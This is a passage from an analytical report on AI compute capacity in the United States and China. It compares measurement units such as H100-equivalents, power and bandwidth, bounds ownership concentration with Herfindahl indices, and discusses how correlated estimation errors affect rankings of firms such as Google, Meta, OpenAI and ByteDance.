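|---|---|---|---|
| Peak arithmetic (H100e) | 32,000 | 123,000 | 0.26 |
| IT power (megawatts) | 169 | 221 | 0.76 |
| Chips | 213,000 | 160,000 | 1.3 |
| Memory bandwidth (H100 = 1) | 255,000 | 153,000 | 1.7 |

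Depending on the unit, Zhangbei is anywhere from a quarter of Ulanqab's size to two-thirds larger. These are estimates for the full sites.

China's share of the world total also rises when compute is measured by electrical power. At the rates implied by Zhangbei and by Cunningham's estimate for DeepSeek's chips, China's H20s and 910Cs together would draw about 2.1 gigawatts. That is roughly a tenth of the 20 gigawatts the world's AI chips and servers would need, but these chips provide only 3.6% of the world's arithmetic capacity.

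Measuring by power instead of H100e changes the gaps between the leading American labs much less, because their chips are more alike. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 1.4 times as much power as Anthropic and 1.5 times as many H100e.

Power figures also need careful labels, because a company could describe the same fleet as one gigawatt or two. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that the chips sold up to then needed over 10 gigawatts. Epoch AI counts only the chips' own maximum draw and says that a whole data center typically needs about twice as much.

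Power is more useful for comparing how much work systems can do per megawatt. Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models and hardware, replays real coding tasks to find how many agents a system can run per megawatt at an acceptable speed. Cunningham's model suggests that such a test would show a large gap between Huawei's chip generations. The 910C uses about three times as much energy per token as the newer 950DT, which uses roughly as much as Nvidia's GB300.

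### Choosing a unit

| Question | Most suitable unit |
|---|---|
| Who could train the largest model? | H100e, with a discount for Huawei's chips |
| Who could serve the most users? | Measured tokens or agents at a given response speed |
| How dependent is China on foreign suppliers? | H100e for training and bandwidth for inference, by designer |
| How large is a data center whose chips are unknown? | IT power |
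| How many chips must a factory make or a customs office track? | Number of chips |

The right measurements for comparing how much capacity firms have to serve users don't yet exist for most Chinese fleets. Until they do, analysts can report shares of arithmetic and bandwidth side by side, but the true share may fall outside the range between them, because Nvidia's linked racks can perform better than either specification suggests. H100e remains the most practical default for comparing firms, since analysts can calculate it for almost every chip. It works well for American owners, whose chips mostly have similar ratios of bandwidth to arithmetic, but much less well for a Chinese platform with many H20s.

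## Which country's compute is more concentrated, and how sure is the answer?

Ownership of AI compute is more concentrated in the United States than in China. At the end of 2025, Google owned about 29% of the American total, and the four largest owners had 78%. In China, ByteDance owned about 14% of the total and the four big platforms 38%, not counting smuggled chips. China could match the American figure only if one or two unidentified owners held most of the chips that analysts can't assign to anyone. If we count users instead of owners, the evidence is too weak to say which country's compute is more concentrated.

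### Setting limits on the unknown owners

The Herfindahl index requires every firm's share, and neither country has a complete list, but we can still calculate limits for the index. Let S be the sum of the named firms' squared shares, R the share of the stock belonging to unnamed firms, and m the largest share any one unnamed firm could have.

If thousands of tiny owners split R, their squared shares add almost nothing, so the index is close to S. For the upper limit, take an unnamed firm with share u. Since u is no larger than m, u² is no larger than m × u. Adding this up over all the unnamed firms gives at most m × R:

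S ≤ HHI ≤ S + (R × m)

If no unnamed firm is larger than the smallest named one, m is the smallest named share.

The US calculation uses a total of 17 million H100e, near the middle of the range of 15.8 to 18.0 million. With that total, the eight named firms' squared shares add up to 0.176, and the unnamed firms' combined share, R, is 7%. A neocloud such as Lambda could easily own more than Tesla, the smallest named firm at 0.7%, so a safer upper limit for any unnamed firm is the 5% share of CoreWeave, by far the largest neocloud. The unnamed firms then add at most 0.07 × 0.05, or 0.0035, to the index. This puts the index between 0.176 and 0.179, equivalent to just under six equal-sized firms.

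For China, the central estimates for the four platforms give S = 0.041. Baidu is the smallest of the four, with 4%, and unnamed owners hold the remaining 62% (R). If no unnamed owner is larger than Baidu, the upper limit is 0.041 + (0.62 × 0.04), or 0.066.

| Owned compute, end of 2025 | Largest firm | Four largest | Herfindahl index | Effective number of firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | | | | |
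| Total of 15.8 million H100e | 32% | 84% | 0.20 | 4.9 |
| Total of 17 million | 29% | 78% | 0.176–0.179 | 5.6–5.7 |
| Total of 18 million | 28% | 74% | 0.157–0.163 | 6.1–6.4 |
| **China** | | | | |
| Central estimates, no unnamed owner larger than Baidu | 14% | 38% | 0.041–0.066 | 15–24 |
| The same, but unnamed owners can be as large as ByteDance | 14% | 38–57% | 0.041–0.129 | 8–24 |
| ByteDance at its high estimate, others central | 23% | 47% | 0.076–0.097 | 10–13 |
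| Smuggled chips included, platforms have none | 10% | 26% | 0.019–0.039 | 26–53 |

The ranges don't overlap in any of these cases, or when Google's own holding varies. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 4.25 to 5.85 million H100e for that holding, which widens the range of the American index to between 0.15 and 0.22. Measuring by memory bandwidth instead of arithmetic would raise the main Chinese range to between 0.08 and 0.10, still below the American range.

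The weakest part of the Chinese calculation is the assumption that no unnamed owner has more compute than Baidu. Baidu has only about 55,000 H100e in the central case, and a telecom operator such as China Mobile could plausibly own more. The table therefore includes a case in which unnamed owners can be as large as ByteDance. Even then, the Chinese index is at most 0.13.

To match the American index of 0.176, China would need a hidden owner with about 500,000 H100e, or nearly 60% of the chips in the count that don't belong to the platforms. Two hidden owners with about 355,000 each would also be enough, but three equal ones would not, because there aren't enough chips outside the platforms.

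The Chinese state could be such an owner. If it counts as one firm and controls the roughly 590,000 H100e of Huawei chips that the platforms don't own, the Chinese index is about 0.23, equivalent to 4.4 firms, and China's compute is more concentrated than that of the United States. But the American figures assign chips to whoever controls them, and no single manager can move work among computing centers built by dozens of cities as Google can among its own. Treating the centers as separate owners is therefore more consistent, though a national program to pool them would weaken that argument.

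One outside source offers a check on the largest Chinese share. Based on a survey of more than 1,000 buildings, *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that the largest Chinese hyperscaler leases a fifth of the country's data center capacity. The tenant is probably ByteDance, and a fifth is not far from its estimated 14% of owned chips. But the survey figure counts leased space and includes buildings full of ordinary servers, so it can only confirm that ByteDance's estimated share is roughly the right size.

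### Counting users instead of owners

American compute looks much less concentrated when measured by who uses it rather than who owns it, because Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle rent out so much of theirs. At the end of 2025, about 13 million H100e of American-owned compute was probably running for users other than Chinese firms. This estimate assumes that 80% of the 17 million H100e owned by American firms was installed, and subtracts a rough allowance for Chinese tenants. The 80% is the worldwide share if installation lags by one quarter.

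Google's own use can be estimated from the figures behind Epoch AI's estimate for DeepMind. Google had about 3.42 million H100e running. Half of that served its internal products and research, and DeepMind's models accounted for about 35% of the cloud half:

1.71 million + (0.35 × 1.71 million) = 2.31 million H100e

Meta used about 1.81 million, including a little rented compute. Those two companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 7.7 million, and their squared shares add up to 0.08. If no other company used more than xAI, the index is at most 0.10.

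Microsoft and Amazon may well not meet that condition. Both have AI labs and run AI in their own products, and Epoch AI says it doesn't know much about the scale of their labs. If each used 1.5 million H100e, the index would be about 0.11.

The Chinese figures below add the low and high cases for compute that ByteDance rents abroad, plus Tencent's Japanese deal.

| Compute used, end of 2025 | Largest user | Four largest | Herfindahl index |
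|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18% (Google) | 54% | 0.08–0.11 |
| China, ByteDance rents 150,000 H100e | 17% (ByteDance) | 36% | 0.04–0.06 |
| China, ByteDance rents 625,000 H100e | 34% (ByteDance) | 49% | 0.13–0.14 |

The American range lies between the two Chinese cases, so which country's compute is more concentrated depends on how much ByteDance rents. Smuggled chips would lower the Chinese index if they belong mostly to small owners. In the high case, it would fall to about 0.08 or 0.09, about the same as the American index.

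The Chinese rows are also calculated as if the platforms use every chip they own, because nobody has published how much of their hardware serves cloud customers. ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu all rent out some compute, so China's true index by use is probably lower than calculated here. The only safe conclusion is that American compute is clearly more concentrated by ownership.

### Errors that move together

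Overlapping intervals do not necessarily mean that the order of two firms is in doubt. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned 0.95 to 1.58 million H100e of Nvidia chips at the end of 2025 and Meta 1.42 to 2.37 million. On their face, the intervals leave room for Google to have more. But both estimates multiply a buyer's share by the same total:

Google's Nvidia chips ÷ Meta's Nvidia chips = (Google's share × total) ÷ (Meta's share × total) = Google's share ÷ Meta's share

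An error in the estimate of Nvidia's total sales cancels out when firms are compared. If Nvidia sold 15% less compute than the model assumes, Google's central estimate falls from 1.23 to 1.05 million and Meta's from 1.84 to 1.56 million, so Meta still has 50% more. The intervals are wide partly because they include this shared error. Epoch AI warns about this and notes that overlapping intervals may no longer overlap once the total is held fixed.

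An error in the split, by contrast, moves chips from one buyer to another. One percentage point of Nvidia's 2025 data center revenue corresponds to about 0.11 million H100e. Moving about three points from Meta to Google would make their Nvidia holdings equal. The order of Amazon and Meta by total compute is much easier to change. Amazon leads by about 0.2 million H100e, and moving one point from Amazon to Meta would erase that lead.

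Errors in Nvidia's total, or in how it is divided among customers, barely change the concentration index. If Nvidia's total is 10% too high, correcting it would raise the American index from 0.176 to about 0.178, because Google relies less on Nvidia than its rivals do. Moving three percentage points of Nvidia's 2025 revenue from Microsoft to Meta would lower the index to 0.174. An error in the remainder has a larger effect. An error in the American total as large as Epoch AI's double count of Oracle's chips would lower the index from 0.176 to 0.157.

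Correlation between errors also affects the range for a single firm. Epoch AI samples the errors in its estimates of Google's Nvidia chips and TPUs independently, but says one could argue for a correlation in either direction. If both errors always went in the same direction, Google's range would be 4.0 to 6.1 million H100e. If they always offset each other, because money spent on TPUs was not available for Nvidia chips, the range would be about 4.7 to 5.5 million. Both ranges are above Microsoft's 3.5 million.

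It is uncertain whether OpenAI or DeepMind had more compute. The two estimates rest on different evidence, so their errors should be mostly unrelated, although both depend on the same assumption about installation times. If the errors are independent and roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, the published intervals imply only about a 60% chance that OpenAI had more.

The same calculation puts OpenAI ahead of Anthropic with a probability of about 90%, and OpenAI's larger fundraising makes that order more certain still.

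### Which of the other errors matter most?

The table ranks six further problems by how much they could change a leading firm's share.

| Source of error | Possible effect |
|---|---|
| Smuggled chips with unknown owners | ByteDance's share of owned compute could be 10% if it has none of them, 18% with a quarter and 42% with all |
| Offshore rentals | ByteDance's share of used compute could be 17% or 34% |
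| Deployment lag | Google's share falls from 29% to 28%, or to 24% if it was slow to install its chips |
| Unsold inventory | Google's share falls to about 27% if Nvidia counts as an owner |
| Retired chips | Less than one percentage point for ByteDance |
| Joint ventures | xAI's share falls from 3.2% to 2.4% |

ByteDance would need smuggled chips equivalent to about 400,000 H100s, or 60% of Epoch AI's central estimate of the smuggled total, to have as large a share of Chinese compute as Google has of American compute. The evidence mostly points to smaller buyers. One vendor told The New York Times that companies ordered 200 to 300 chips at a time, and another described an order of 2,000. A broker arranged a $120 million purchase of about 2,400 chips for an electrical appliance maker.

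However, these reports come from the open resale market, where journalists can find sellers. A few large companies could have bought most of the chips in the much bigger Supermicro and Megaspeed cases. Epoch AI says it doesn't know how much the buyers of smuggled chips and the official Chinese buyers overlap.

**Offshore rentals.** These don't affect shares of ownership, but they largely decide which country is more concentrated by use.

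A longer deployment lag leaves every owner with fewer chips in operation, which changes total running compute much more than each owner's share. If Google had 69% of its chips in operation and every other American owner had 74%, as Meta did, Google's share of running compute was 28%. If Google had only 60% in operation and the others had 80%, its share was 24%.

Epoch AI reports that Nvidia held $21 billion of unsold inventory at the end of 2025 and leaves it out of the ownership figures. At $16,000 per H100e, that would be about 1.3 million H100e, more than Oracle owned. This estimate is very rough, since inventory is normally valued at cost and can include unfinished parts. Leaving these chips out seems right, because nobody could run a model on them yet.

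The totals count purchased chips, and ChinaTalk says it hasn't subtracted those that have burned out. Firms can retire weaker hardware quickly. Epoch AI assumes that CoreWeave retired about half of its 2022 fleet during 2023. But so much of the stock is new that subtracting old chips would change firms' shares little. If every A100 in China had stopped working, and ByteDance had owned a quarter of them, its share would fall from 14.2% to 13.6%.

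**Joint ventures.** The effect in the table comes from assigning half of Colossus 2's roughly 278,000 H100e to its outside investors. This error is small now but will grow as more projects with outside owners open.

### The national lead and the lead of the largest firms

A country's lead in total compute can be larger or smaller than the lead of its biggest firm. Let A be the American total and a the largest American firm's share of it, and let C and c be the same for China. The largest firms own aA and cC, so:

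aA ÷ cC = (A ÷ C) × (a ÷ c)

Google and ByteDance have the most compute in their respective countries. The ratio of Google's compute to ByteDance's equals the ratio of US to Chinese compute times the ratio of the two firms' domestic shares. Google's lead over ByteDance is therefore larger than the US lead over China whenever Google has the larger share of its own country's compute.

| Comparison | National ratio | Ratio of domestic shares | Ratio of the two firms |
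|---|---|---|---|
| Google and ByteDance, owned, no smuggled chips | 12.4 | 2.1 | 26 |
| With smuggled chips, none of them ByteDance's | 8.4 | 3.1 | 26 |
| With smuggled chips, a quarter of them ByteDance's | 8.4 | 1.7 | 14 |
| OpenAI and ByteDance, used, low rental case | 6.6 | 0.8 | 5 |
| OpenAI and ByteDance, used, high rental case | 5.4 | 0.4 | 2 |

A better national total wouldn't necessarily improve a comparison of firms. In the second row, adding smuggled chips to China's total cuts the American lead by a third, but if ByteDance owns none of those chips, Google still has 26 times as much compute as ByteDance.

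In the last two rows, which leave out smuggled chips, American firms used five to seven times as much compute as Chinese firms, but OpenAI used only two to five times as much as ByteDance. Several American labs divide their country's compute, each with a modest share, whereas one company may use a third of China's. Google's 26-fold lead in ownership is a poor starting point for estimating how large a model each side could train, because Google had rented much of that compute to other companies.

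OpenAI's lead is probably larger than it appears in those rows. The high rental case includes capacity that was not yet running at the end of 2025. The ByteDance figures also cover the whole company, including the systems that choose videos for TikTok. If ByteDance's model developers got about half of its chips, the share Google's and Meta's labs got from their parent companies, OpenAI had about four to ten times their compute.

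The national ratio also depends on what is counted. Everlyn and colleagues put total data center capacity at 56 gigawatts in the United States by the end of 2026 and over 24 gigawatts in China, a ratio of only 2.3. This is not a direct measure of AI compute, because data centers also hold ordinary servers and Chinese chips do less work per watt. Even this simpler quantity is hard to measure, since published estimates of China's capacity differ by a factor of 15.

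Chips located in the United States account for 72% of the compute sold since 2022, and chips in China account for about 10%, a ratio of about 7. That gap seems to be widening, since 何 reports that 78% of the compute added in the first half of 2026 went to the United States. The gap between the largest firms will widen too, unless ByteDance's share of Chinese compute is rising or the largest American firm's share is falling.

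### Does each top hyperscaler own more than all of China?

When Epoch AI launched its ownership data in April 2026, it wrote that Chinese companies together owned "less than any single top US hyperscaler". Its Chinese total, which left out smuggled chips and the smaller Chinese designers, was about 1.16 million H100e, half of Meta's 2.3 million. On that count, the claim is true of Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, but not of Oracle, which was roughly level with China at just over 1 million.

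The Chinese total is 2.03 million H100e with the smaller designers and the central estimate for smuggling included. Meta's total is still higher, but only by about 14%. Smuggled chips would have to reach about 0.94 million H100e for the Chinese total to match Meta's, which is well within the range of 0.29 to 1.6 million in Epoch AI's later report.

The ranges for the Chinese total and for each hyperscaler's holding give a rough probability that China had more. Assuming independent errors that are bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale:

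| Hyperscaler | Holding (million H100e) | Chance that all Chinese firms together owned more |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 | negligible |
| Microsoft | 3.5 | about 1% |
| Amazon | 2.5 | about 20% |
| Meta | 2.3 | about 30% |

The statement is therefore safe for Google and Microsoft but only probable for Amazon and Meta. Epoch AI also argued that smuggling was unlikely to reach the "millions of chips" needed to significantly close the gap between Chinese companies and the American hyperscalers. This claim is better supported, since the later report's central estimate is 466,000 smuggled chips and its upper limit is 1.1 million. Even at the top of the range for China's total, 3 million H100e, Chinese firms would have owned about a fifth as much compute as the five hyperscalers combined.
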